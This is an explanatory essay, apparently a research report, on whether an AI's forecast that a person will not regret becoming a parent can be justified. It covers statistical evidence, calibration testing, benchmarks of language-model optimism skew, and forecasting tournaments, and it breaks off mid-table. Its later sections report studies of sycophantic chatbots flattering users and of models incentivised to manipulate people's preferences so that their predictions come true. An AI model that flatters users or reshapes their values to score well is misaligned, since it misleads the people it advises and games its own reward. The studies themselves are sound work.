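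Some philosophers think the problem is a lack of sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the believer would not hold it if it were false. The Blue Bus Company would run 75% of the buses even if another company's bus had hit the pedestrian, so a belief based on that figure is not sensitive. The AI's belief about Nadia probably isn't either. If she were going to regret having a child because her partner would leave her in eight years, the AI would have the same information about her today and would still give her a 99% chance of not regretting it.

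Others require safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false given the evidence. Any lottery ticket could easily have won, so the belief that a particular ticket has lost is not safe. Nadia's regret could depend on a job offer abroad or a baby who hardly sleeps. Since such things happen easily, the belief that she won't regret having a child is not safe, even if few parents in her position regret it.

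Ross points out that both requirements may be too strict. If many credible witnesses agree and no evidence contradicts them, a court seems entitled to believe them even if they are all mistaken. But the court's belief would then fail both requirements, because a false belief is never sensitive and, on the usual definition, never safe.

Smith's own proposal allows for justified false beliefs. Evidence gives a belief "normic support" if, given that evidence, it would be abnormal for the belief to be false and its falsity would need a special explanation. Someone who seems to see a red wall has normic support for believing that it is red. If the wall is actually white, there must be a special explanation, such as a hidden red light. No special explanation is needed if ticket 5472 wins. Littlejohn and Dutant (2020), in *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality*, agree that the proposal explains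 the difference between these cases well. Ross reports the philosopher Marcello Di Bello's worry that it would also rule out evidence such as fingerprints, which can mislead in well-understood ways.

By this standard, a 99% forecast would not justify the belief that Nadia will have no regret. If she did regret having her child, the reasons could be quite ordinary, and the AI would already have expected one parent in a hundred to feel that way. If Nadia says at 44 that she has no regret, and the AI has no reason to doubt her, her word would justify the belief, because it would take something like shame or self-deception for what she says to be false. But she could say so only after making the choice, when she no longer needed the forecast.

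Smith also argues that a justified belief should withstand some contrary evidence. If he overhears a stranger say that ticket 5472 won, he should believe it immediately, which suggests that he had no justification for believing that it had lost. In the same way, if Nadia says at 44 that she wishes she had stayed childless, the AI shouldn't use an old 99% forecast as a reason to keep its belief.

### When confidence is enough

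These objections apply to outright belief. Smith accepts that someone can justifiably believe, and even know, that a ticket is 99.99% likely to have lost. An AI with good data could likewise justifiably believe that Nadia has an 85% chance of having no regret, though it would need reason to trust the data and the model as well as the arithmetic.

Ross notes that a court has to reach a verdict, while an individual can act on a degree of confidence. Nadia doesn't need a verdict. If she compares her options by expected utility, she uses probabilities rather than outright beliefs. Some philosophers argue that we should blame people only if we fully believe they did wrong, but that standard doesn't apply to forecasting regret, which doesn't involve blaming anyone.

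So the AI can give Nadia a well-founded probability whichever of these views is right. Telling her "you will not regret it" is much harder to defend. Some philosophers hold that people should assert only what they know, and many agree that we can't know a lottery ticket has lost from the odds alone.

Knowing even a probability may require more than a calibrated model. Ross describes Sarah Moss's view that people can know probabilities, but only if they can rule out certain ways of being wrong. If Moss is right, an AI that told Nadia she was 94% likely to have no regret, without checking whether ambivalent people have more regret, might not know that probability.

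Steele and Colyvan's *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes* focuses on legal cases in which the probability of guilt or liability comes from a single statistical model. Relying on one model should worry us because, in Nadia's case, either figure would have looked reasonable if the AI had built only the model that produced it.

### A model that nobody can explain

Grouping people by age and job is easy to understand. But an AI's forecast might come from a neural network with billions of parameters, and there may be no one who can explain why it gave Nadia 85% instead of 75%. Whether such a forecast can be justified depends partly on what justification is.

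According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that usually produces true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to understand the process. Most people can't explain how they recognise a friend's face, but they are still justified in believing that they are seeing their friend. For forecasts, the natural equivalent of reliability is accurate probabilities. On this view, a belief based on the network's forecast is justified even if nobody understands the network, as long as its forecasts are accurate.

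But reliabilism has its own reference class problem, called the generality problem. The network that produced Nadia's forecast may be reliable about life events in general, less reliable about regret, and unreliable about the regrets of ambivalent people. Her forecast falls into all three categories. The threshold for reliability matters too. If being right 89% of the time is enough, the German figure would justify an AI in telling every prospective parent "you will not regret it", which is hard to accept.

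According to evidentialism, a belief is justified if it fits the believer's evidence. This doesn't rule out relying on opaque models. Someone can trust a thermometer without knowing how it works, because they have evidence that thermometers are accurate. Similarly, an unexplained forecast of 85% could be good evidence for Nadia if she knew that outcomes the model had given an 85% chance happened about 85% of the time. Without that knowledge, she has little reason to prefer 85% to any other number.

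Reliabilists and evidentialists disagree about an accurate model that nobody has tested. A reliabilist can say that its forecasts are justified, while an evidentialist will say that nobody yet has reason to believe them. They also disagree about a model that passed every test but later became inaccurate, for example because childcare became much more expensive. Evidentialists say people can keep trusting it until they have reason to suspect a change, but reliabilists say they can't, because the model is no longer reliable.

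Testing matters in practice on both views, because evidentialists need a track record as evidence and reliabilists need one to find out whether the model is reliable. An explanation of how the model works would also help, especially if it showed that the model relied on irrelevant or outdated information.

### Forecasts that take ten years to check

Dawid says a forecaster who has passed suitable tests deserves "some limited confidence". Weather forecasters can be tested every day. A forecast Nadia uses in 2026 can't be checked until 2036, and by then developers will probably have replaced the model that made it.

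To check an 85% forecast to within two percentage points, researchers would also need to learn the outcomes of about 1,200 people who received it. They would need a similar number for each group they wanted to check separately, such as ambivalent people in their mid-thirties.

Most users would never report back, which is a more serious problem than the wait. Suppose the AI gives 1,000 people a 94% chance of no regret, and all of them have a child. Ten years later, 200 of them answer a follow-up message, and 188 of those, or 94%, say they have no regrets. But if 12% of the 800 who didn't answer have regrets, the figure for the whole group is 89%. Without any assumptions about the people who didn't answer, it could be anywhere from 19% to 99%.

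A developer would therefore learn more by choosing a few thousand users at random, with their consent, and working hard to reach them all than by collecting messages from a million volunteers. The developer should record each forecast when the AI makes it, along with the model version and the question about regret whose answer will show whether the forecast was right.

Testing the model on people whose outcomes are already known would take weeks instead of a decade. Researchers could take a survey that began in 2010, give the model only what participants said before they had children, and compare its forecasts with what they said ten years later. But if the model was trained on later data, that data might include information about the participants' later lives or research on the same survey, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Even a fair test would only show how well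 the model predicted regret among people who became parents in the 2010s.

Researchers could also check forecasts of regret after one or two years. If those were badly calibrated, Nadia would have little reason to trust the ten-year forecasts. Good calibration would be weaker evidence in favor of the ten-year forecasts, because regret may rise or fall as a child grows up. Success at predicting elections or illnesses would give Nadia even less reason to trust them.

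### What Nadia needs to know

Suppose a developer did all this and found that the AI's forecasts of regret were accurate. Its forecast for Nadia would then be well supported, but she might still not be justified in relying on it. If she knows nothing about the tests, she can't tell this AI from an untested chatbot that gives the same figure just as confidently.

Conversely, if Nadia reads a convincing report of a test that the developer never ran, she may be justified in trusting a forecast that has no real support.

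She needs good reason to think that someone has tested the model on regret about parenthood over about ten years, and that the test included people as ambivalent as she is. She doesn't need to understand how the model works. She also needs to know that few people dropped out of the test, and that the 85% she received is the kind of forecast the researchers tested. A conversational AI might have good evidence for 85% but tell her "I think you'd be really happy with your decision", which nobody has tested. An independent evaluator could check most of this for her, just as regulators check medical tests for patients.

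Believing the AI's forecast outright requires such checks, even though people often take each other's word without them. Smith thinks it is reasonable, for example, to believe a colleague who says that a staff meeting starts at two, if there is no reason to doubt her. But the colleague is in a position to know when the meeting starts, while nobody is in a position to know whether Nadia will have regrets in ten years. If Nadia believes outright that she won't, because the AI said so, she is relying on a claim for which the AI had only odds.

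### Treating a person as a case

Some people object to such predictions on moral grounds, even when they are accurate. Ross quotes the philosopher David Wasserman's objection that relying on bare statistics ignores a defendant's "capacity to diverge from his associates or from his past". Nadia might similarly object to being told what usually happens to people like her, as though she couldn't turn out differently. This objection is about respect, whereas Villiger's doubt is about whether a personalised forecast rests on her own values.

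Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, imagines a patient who has left written instructions refusing palliative care, which relieves pain and other symptoms. The doctors provide it anyway, because 99.94% of people with the patient's characteristics want it. Nobody proposes using predictions this way, but the patient seems to have a serious complaint, even if people are sometimes wrong about what they want and the statistics are more likely to be right.

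One explanation is that the doctors treat the patient's preferences as if they were determined by age, sex and education, even though people can form and revise their preferences for reasons. Sharadin leans toward the reply that there is no real problem. Suppose he brings his host wine instead of beer because he knows that she listens to National Public Radio, and its listeners tend to prefer wine. She may be offended if he says only "I know you listen to NPR", because it sounds as though he thinks her taste comes from her listening habits. But if he explains that he wanted to bring something she would like and was going by a correlation, she has no reason to be offended. He can use the correlation without denying that she chose her tastes for herself.

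The AI can do the same by naming the group its figure comes from and adding, "I can't tell from this whether you would be among the 85%." If it said "Knowing you, you won't regret it," it would be predicting how Nadia herself will respond to parenthood.

Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, raises an objection to predicting patients' preferences that better wording doesn't answer. It appeals to patients' higher-order preferences, which are preferences about their preferences and how others deal with them. Someone might not want an algorithm to predict their values at all, however accurate it is. An unconscious patient can't object, but Nadia asked for the forecast and can ignore it. She would have a much stronger complaint if a fertility clinic made the same forecast without asking her and used it to refuse her treatment.

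The choice of groups can also be unfair. Ross notes that relying on statistics about race or sex may add to a pattern of oppression. If parents from a poor minority had more regret because they received less help, an AI that used ethnicity to predict regret might discourage more of them from having children, even if its forecasts were perfectly calibrated. The help they can expect might predict regret just as well, and using it would direct attention to something that other people could change.

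Refusing to use statistics can also wrong people. Ross (2021), in *Justice in epistemic gaps*, argues that courts should sometimes hold companies liable on statistical evidence alone, because people harmed by a drug or an industrial process may otherwise get no justice when nobody can show which company was responsible. Nadia would also lose something if the AI withheld the 85% figure out of respect for her individuality, because she would still have to decide and might do so believing her risk of regret was 40%.

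## Are a language model's stated forecasts reliable?

A chatbot that Nadia asks today is unlikely to have a tested model of regret to use. It will usually write its forecast as it writes everything else, by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It may search the web or reason at length first, but the "90%" in its reply might not be based on any count of parents.

### Two answers that should add up

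One way to check such numbers without waiting ten years is to see whether they agree with each other. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 language models 60 short scenarios about things like exams, business plans and exercise routines. They asked for the chance of success and, in a separate request, the chance of failure. The two answers should add up to 100, and a score called skew measures how far they miss:

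skew = chance of success − (100 − chance of failure)

In one scenario, a student has attended most classes but finds some topics unfamiliar. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing. The second answer implies an 80% chance of passing, so the skew is 72 − 80 = −8.

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew optimistic and a negative skew pessimistic. Fourteen of the 16 models were optimistic on average, with skews from 4.2 to 16.6 points. GPT-5.4 was one of them, at 10.0, despite its answers about the student. The two pessimistic models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7.

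"Optimistic" is a doubtful name for a positive skew. The skew is the chance of success plus the chance of failure minus 100, so it is positive whenever the two answers add up to more than 100, whichever is higher. A model that gave an 80% chance of success and a 30% chance of failure would score +10, but so would a pessimistic model that gave 30% and 80%. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gave good outcomes an average of about 57% and bad outcomes about 56%, so it seems to have rated whatever the question mentioned as fairly likely. If a chatbot did this with regret, Nadia would get a reassuring number if she asked how likely she was to have no regret, and a worrying one if she asked how likely she was to regret her choice.

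The benchmark also tests consistency, not accuracy, because its scenarios are invented and have no outcomes to compare with the answers. A model that greatly overrated everyone's chances would still have a skew of 0 if its two answers always added up to 100.

Small changes to a scenario had large effects. In the two models tested, adding one encouraging sentence, such as that the student had already got several practice questions right, raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, while adding a discouraging one lowered them by 7 to 10. Some movement is reasonable, because the added sentence is evidence. But if forecasts of regret are equally sensitive, Nadia's forecast could shift by more than the 11% base rate depending on whether she happens to mention her lovely niece or last night's argument with her partner. Estimates can also move in the wrong direction, as they did in 28% to 33% of comparisons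 when Cho and Koshiyama gave five models steadily stronger evidence in English.

They also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and told it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, only about a third of its skew.

Models did much better when a scenario stated the base rate, for example that a graduate programme admits 25% of applicants. All of them repeated the figure exactly. This takes no judgement, but it means a chatbot with the German survey result can at least start from it.

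The training that turns a language model into a chat assistant can change its skew substantially. Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after this training. Skew rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama models, made by Meta, and fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen models, made by Alibaba. Nadia might therefore get different numbers from two chatbots that have learned much the same facts about parents.

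Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found that asking a model for several estimates and averaging them didn't reliably make its answers more accurate. The models tested included the more recent GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In one experiment, asking models to say how much weight each estimate deserved made their answers worse. On problems with a calculable right answer, the average error grew by 2.75 percentage points.

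### How good a gain feels

To forecast regret, a language model has to judge how the good and bad parts of a life would feel. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between 20p and £12, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy).

When nine chat models rated each outcome in a separate request, eight rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale, but losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom. People who do this task rate gains and losses about equally.

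The amount of money mattered surprisingly little. Marks and Vollberg fitted curves of the form

strength of feeling = *β* × amount^*ρ*

If the exponent *ρ* is 1, doubling the money doubles the feeling, but if *ρ* is 0.2, doubling the money increases the feeling by only 15% (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). For outcomes rated one at a time, *ρ* was between 0.01 and 0.37, so some models rated winning 20p almost as highly as winning £12.

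When two of the models rated all the outcomes in a single list, where they could compare them, *ρ* rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, which is close to proportional. One model no longer responded more strongly to gains than to losses, and the other now responded slightly more strongly to losses.

These were the models' own first-person ratings, not predictions of how a user would feel, and they don't show that the models feel anything. In Powdthavee's study, where models did predict other people's life satisfaction, their predictions for people with similar incomes were too alike. A £12 bet is also very different from having a child. But if predictions about users had the same fault as the first-person ratings, a chatbot that considered each part of parenthood separately might overrate the joys relative to the sleepless nights, and rate a small joy nearly as highly as a large one. Asking it to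 compare all the parts in one list could change its forecast, but wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate.

### Telling Nadia what she hopes to hear

Nadia's messages will probably reveal which answer she wants. There is good evidence that language models are sycophantic when giving personal advice, meaning that they tend to agree with or flatter users too much. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with human advisers. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user was doing 47% more than the humans did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said that the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

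In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automatic grader found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of about 38,000 real conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. It was 18% when users pushed back against what Claude had said and 9% when they didn't. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in a test on relationship advice. Anthropic used its own model to grade its own product, and that model may miscategorise conversations, but the comparison between conversations with and without pushback is still informative.

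These studies measured praise and agreement rather than probabilities. Cho and Koshiyama looked for sycophancy in probabilities by changing "a person" in a scenario to "you" or "a close friend", which moved estimates by less than two points. But the scenarios contained no hint of what the user wanted to hear. Nadia might tell a chatbot on Monday that she longs for a baby and on Thursday that she can't bear to give up her freedom. A sycophantic chatbot could reassure her first that she wouldn't regret having a child and then that she wouldn't regret staying childless.

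Users can't easily detect sycophancy by judging how good the advice seems. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and trusted the model more. But sycophantic language doesn't always lead to bad advice. In the experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a measurably sycophantic model still made people's answers more accurate on average on questions that had a correct answer. The researchers acknowledge that the effect could be worse for choices tied to a person's identity, and having a child is a clear example.

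Overconfidence is a separate fault. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) presents a scheme for classifying real conversations with AI, and its examples of inappropriate confidence include "certain claims about unknowable futures". An unqualified "you will not regret it" would fit that description even if Nadia had not hinted at what she hoped to hear.

### Doing something or doing nothing

A chatbot might also favour one of Nadia's options because it looks like doing nothing. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied this tendency, called omission bias, in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. The study's preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than a representative sample of Americans did. All the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so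 rewording a question could reverse their advice. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases also appeared in more realistic dilemmas, where human participants showed neither.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 218 dilemmas, each worded in two ways. In one version of a dilemma about a badly injured deer, a friend is waiting to be told whether to put it down. In the other, the friend will do it unless someone stops them. If a model answers "no" to both "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" and "Will you stop your friend?", the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second, so the answers can't reflect a view about what is best for the deer.

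The share of cases in which a model answered "no" to both questions ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the small model Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 2.0 Flash more often answered "yes" to both, in 23% of cases. These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues chose cases on which moral theories conflict. Doing nothing always meant answering "no", so the test can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a habit of saying "no".

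We don't know whether a chatbot would lean towards parenthood or away from it in Nadia's case. Staying childless may look like inaction, but her choice is personal rather than a moral dilemma, and the evidence on everyday choices is mixed. Jhang cites one earlier study in which models preferred change on average and another in which they preferred the status quo. In a small trial by Cho and Koshiyama, six of seven models seemed cautious when they separately rated how strongly they would recommend an action and its alternative. But that score has the same symmetry as before, so a model that gave the action 40 out of 100 and the alternative 23 would count as very cautious, at −37, although it preferred the action.

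### Forecasts that somebody can score

These faults don't prevent AI systems from forecasting well. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI systems ("bots") and professional forecasters answer the same questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 a team of ten professionals beat a team of ten leading bots by 1.25 points per question on 99 shared questions, down from 20.03 in a tournament a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points that summer. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant.

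Results on another benchmark are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. That comparison extrapolates from human forecasts collected in 2024.

Typical tournament questions are about how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI will file to go public by a certain date. Each question has written rules for deciding the answer, which is known within months. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that such short-term questions limit what the results can show. Good Judgment has a financial interest here, since its clients pay for human superforecasters, but the objection clearly applies to Nadia's ten-year question.

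The successful bots also do much more than a chatbot answering a question in conversation. The winner of the spring tournament ran several searches at once, consulted different models and combined the results of repeated runs. Metaculus gave even the simpler bots it built a reminder that the world usually changes slowly and a summary of the news, which would not cover whether Nadia will like being a mother.

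The organisers also use known outcomes to find the good bots, choosing the ten for the team by their scores on other questions in the tournament. In summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, while the chosen ten trailed by 0.26. Few people ever report whether they regretted a choice, so Nadia can't tell whether her chatbot would be among the best ten or the other 264.

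Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are easy, so forecasters have to be judged against one another. For instance, a model could be right about 89% of parents just by following the base rate and predicting that none of them will regret having children.

### A test Nadia can run

Nadia can't check her chatbot's forecast against the outcome before she decides, but she can check whether its answers are consistent. She should write one description of her situation and put it at the start of four separate conversations, with any memory feature turned off so that the chatbot can't see its other answers. Then she asks one question in each:

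1. If I have a child, how likely is it that in ten years I will wish, all things considered, that I had stayed childless?
2. If I have a child, how likely is it that in ten years I will not wish this?
3. If I stay childless, how likely is it that in ten years I will wish, all things considered, that I had had a child?
4. If I stay childless, how likely is it that in ten years I will not wish this?

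Answers vary from one attempt to the next, so it is better to ask each question several times and take the average, as Cho and Koshiyama did. Suppose the averages are these (the numbers are invented):

| | No regret | Regret | Total | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a child | 85% | 30% | 115% | +15 |
| Stay childless | 80% | 20% | 100% | 0 |

When Nadia asked about the chance of no regret, the chatbot gave 85% for having a child and 80% for staying childless, so having a child seemed safer. When she asked about the chance of regret, it gave 30% for having a child and 20% for staying childless, so staying childless seemed safer. Which option she seems less likely to regret therefore depends on how she words the question.

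The chatbot's two answers in the first row add up to 115% instead of 100%, so whatever the right probability is, at least one of them must be wrong by 7.5 points or more. Averaging the two chances of no regret that they imply would give 77.5% and remove the inconsistency, but it wouldn't make the result well founded.

Next, Nadia can repeat the first two questions and add that 11% of parents in a large German survey said they regretted becoming parents. The two answers should now add up to about 100%, and the chatbot should be able to justify any large departure from 89%. An answer of 97% puts her risk of regret at 3%, about a quarter of the survey average, and she can ask which fact about her supports that. She can then replace the German figure with the 29% from the Swiss survey. If the chatbot's answer simply drops from about 89% to about 71%, it is repeating whatever figure she supplies.

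She can also test for sycophancy by replying "that seems too low" without new information. The forecast shouldn't change, because her disappointment is hardly evidence about her life in ten years.

A chatbot can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. For example, one that always told everybody "99% no regret, 1% regret" would be consistent. So failing a check is a good reason to distrust a forecast, but passing them all gives it only weak support.

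The test is hardest to complete for staying childless, because Nadia can't get a base rate for that choice from the surveys of parents. If the chatbot gives her a precise figure anyway, she should ask where it came from.

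## What if the forecast changes the person's choice or values?

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about Nadia can affect the outcome it predicts, because she will hear it before she decides and may remember it for years. A forecast that comes true partly because someone made it is self-fulfilling.

### Choice, commitment and hindsight

The most obvious effect is on which option people take. This needn't change anyone's own chance of regret, but it can change the rate among those who take the option. In the earlier example, 54 keen people and 12 hesitant people took some option, and 91% of them had no regret. Suppose an AI tells everyone "91%", and this persuades the other 28 hesitant people to take it too. The share with no regret is now

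(54 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.75) ÷ 94 ≈ 86%

The reassuring forecast has made itself false by attracting people whom the option suits less well.

A forecast can also affect how committed someone is to a choice they have made. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that after choosing, people often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. This happens most often when their preferences were weak or uncertain beforehand, as Nadia's are. A confident forecast might strengthen the effect by giving her less reason to reconsider. But commitment can also do harm, since people who have invested a lot in a failing plan tend to persist with it. Someone who was sure they would never regret emigrating might stay too long in a country that makes them miserable.

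Finally, the forecast can affect how a person judges the result. Suppose Nadia has a bad month at 44 and remembers that the AI gave her a 90% chance of no regret. She might decide she is only tired and stop wishing she had chosen otherwise. She might instead feel something is wrong with her and hide her regret, which would make the forecast look accurate without making it true. Or she might compare motherhood with what she thought the AI had promised, and regret her choice more.

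### Accurate because people believed it

Machine learning researchers call a prediction that affects its own accuracy a performative prediction. Sharadin's *Predicting and Preferring* gives the example of a hedge fund whose model predicts that a share price will fall. The fund publicly bets against the share, other investors lose confidence, and the price falls. The prediction could also make itself false if it provoked a crowd of small investors into buying.

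In an invented example about regret, groups of 100 people like Nadia all have a child, and the AI tells each group something different beforehand.

| What the AI tells them | People with no regret after ten years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 |
| "70% chance of no regret" | 70 |
| "90% chance of no regret" | 90 |
| "99% chance of no regret" | 91 |

The 90% and 70% forecasts are both perfectly calibrated, although 80 people would have had no regret if the AI had made no forecast. Only the 99% forecast is badly wrong. The two calibrated forecasts would pass a calibration test, but the test wouldn't show that either had changed anyone's life.

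The average squared error is 0.09 for the 90% forecast and 0.21 for the 70% forecast, so an AI trained to minimise this error would do better to say 90%. But if the AI instead forecast a 90% chance of regret, and this caused 90 of the 100 people to have regrets, its error would also be 0.09. Minimising the error therefore rewards forecasts that make people more predictable, whether or not those people end up content.

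A developer could measure the effect by recording a forecast for everyone who agrees to take part, but showing it to only a random half of them. In the example, 90% of those who saw the 90% forecast would have no regret, compared with 80% of those who had the same forecast but weren't shown it. The ten-point gap would be the effect of seeing the forecast, as long as seeing it didn't also change who had a child.

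### Evidence that forecasts move people

In *Anticipated regret in shared decision-making*, Speck, Neuman and colleagues (2016) gave 184 healthy women a decision aid about surgery for early breast cancer and asked which operation they would choose. A lumpectomy removes the tumour and saves the breast, while a mastectomy removes the whole breast. According to the decision aid, women live equally long after either. Eighty-eight of the women, chosen at random, received a version with added information about regret, including that 24.1% of women who chose mastectomy had regretted it. In this group, 91% chose lumpectomy, compared with 77% of those given the standard version.

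The percentage may not have caused all of this difference. The new version also described a woman who could not cope with losing her breast and then learned that a similar patient had kept hers and stayed free of cancer. When Speck and colleagues asked what had influenced the women's choices, 20% of the group cited that passage and 16% cited the 24.1% figure. The volunteers were mostly students, with an average age of 22, and none of them was facing the operation. The experiment therefore shows that information about regret can change a hypothetical choice, but it did not test whether that information changes how much regret people later feel.

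A forecast can influence people even if it has no predictive value. Some people in China ask language models to tell their fortunes, often by giving their date and time of birth for a reading in Bazi, a traditional system. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,045 social media posts about this and interviewed 20 users. About 28% of the posts expressed trust in the results, and 36% were sceptical.

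The fortunes rarely changed the interviewees' decisions. More often they strengthened an existing inclination or affected the timing. One person who was close to quitting a job stayed after reading the model's advice not to leave in 2025, which matched worries the person already had. Another, who was miserable at work, received the model's suggestion to treat the office as an "observation game". This person later felt less drained by office politics, though the office hadn't changed, and this kind of influence could turn regret into contentment.

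Before and after a new session, seventeen interviewees also rated how confident they were about something in their future or how likely they were to make a certain decision. Lin and colleagues report an average change of 9.53 points on a 100-point scale, though five interviewees did not change their ratings. There was no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the question for longer.

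### Regret in chat logs

*Who's in Charge?* looks for signs of regret among 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated how far the AI might have distorted the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Where the rating was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened. For actions, these signs included expressions of regret such as "I should have listened to my own intuition".

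The model found such signs for actions in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. In one group of about 50 cases, users regretted sending messages that the AI had drafted or coached them to write, mostly to romantic interests, former partners or relatives. This is different from regretting a choice because a forecast turned out wrong.

We can't infer from this how often people regret following an AI's advice. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they missed anyone who had regrets later and never returned to say so. For that reason they consider 0.018% a likely lower bound, although their classifier also makes mistakes. We also can't tell from a log whether a user would have regretted a message less if they had written it alone. Someone may regret a text message within minutes, whereas Nadia's regret might take years to develop.

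A lack of regret in the logs is also not good evidence that the advice was good. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and most of these users said they still held the beliefs rather than expressing regret. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion were rated positively more often than average.

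### Changing the person to fit the prediction

Sharadin argues that a model trained for accuracy might learn to change people's preferences. Training that rewards only accuracy doesn't distinguish between changing a prediction to match the world and changing the world to match the prediction. For example, if a climate model predicts more than three degrees of warming, burning as much carbon as possible would help make the prediction come true.

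He criticizes using such models to predict patients' preferences. He imagines a model, Happy Patient, that predicts a patient will prefer radiation to surgery. The patient says she prefers surgery. To protect the model's accuracy score, her doctor offers to show her gruesome pictures of surgical mishaps. This is obviously wrong, but a model's predictions can also change people's preferences without anyone manipulating them this way. If a recommendation system predicts that someone will like a type of music, it plays them more of it, and people tend to grow fond of what they hear often.

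Sharadin objects to changing people's preferences in order to make predictions about them accurate. He doesn't object to every prediction that affects preferences, since telling people what they prefer may make them prefer it. Because he knows of no way to be sure that a model has no incentive to change preferences for the sake of accuracy, he thinks ethics boards should block trials with patients until developers can provide that assurance.

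How serious this is for forecasts of regret depends on how developers train the model. A model built from old surveys of parents who never saw a forecast cannot have become more accurate by influencing them. The incentive to influence users arises if the developer retrains the model on its own users' outcomes, or keeps whichever version has the best record with them. This process would be slow if the developer waited ten years for each outcome, but much faster if it asked users a week later whether they felt good about their decision.

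### Which self should the AI serve?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. In the standard model of a decision-making AI, the AI chooses actions to maximise total reward, and a fixed function determines the reward for each action. In the paper's model, the reward depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change that state.

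In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would hate this at first, and his rating of it is −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown more at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, then after three rounds it has

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

which is better than leaving him alone. If it uses only the final Bob's ratings, the first round counts as +100 too, and influencing him pays off immediately. Carroll and colleagues say that judging everything by the final self gives "carte blanche for influence incentives".

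An AI that aims for Nadia to have no regret at 44 is in much the same position, because it lets Nadia at 44 judge everything that came before. It could succeed by helping her choose well or by making her into someone who approves of whatever she chose.

Using her present values instead isn't safe either. In another example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served only his present ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

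Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious rule. The AI may influence someone only if every self the person could become would consider the result at least as good as what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Under this rule, the AI must leave Bob alone. It might also have to say nothing to Nadia, if the mother and the childless woman she could become would disagree about the result. But it isn't clear what doing nothing means once she has asked a question, since "I can't say" could also sway her.

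*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) takes a different approach.

 

That paper suggests treating a change in someone's preferences as safe if it would have happened without the system. In simulations, recommendation systems that kept to such changes could avoid manipulating users and still hold their attention. This test is hard to apply to Nadia, because if she has a child because of the AI's forecast, none of the changes motherhood brings would have happened without it.

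Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for an AI and conclude that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They also point out that the same ratings can seem sinister or benign depending on the story behind them. Bob's ratings could equally belong to a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them, so we can't tell from the ratings alone whether values acquired through influence should count.

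### Training on hindsight

Developers often train chatbots by asking people to rate answers and rewarding the model for high ratings. People usually give these ratings before they know how the advice turned out, so a model can earn a good rating by raising false hopes. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this by simulating what happens after the advice and showing the result to the rater before they rate it. In the paper's experiments, another language model played both the user and the rater during training.

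They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people in an imaginary online shop. Each person needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products had it.

| | Rated immediately | Rated with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (out of 5) before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
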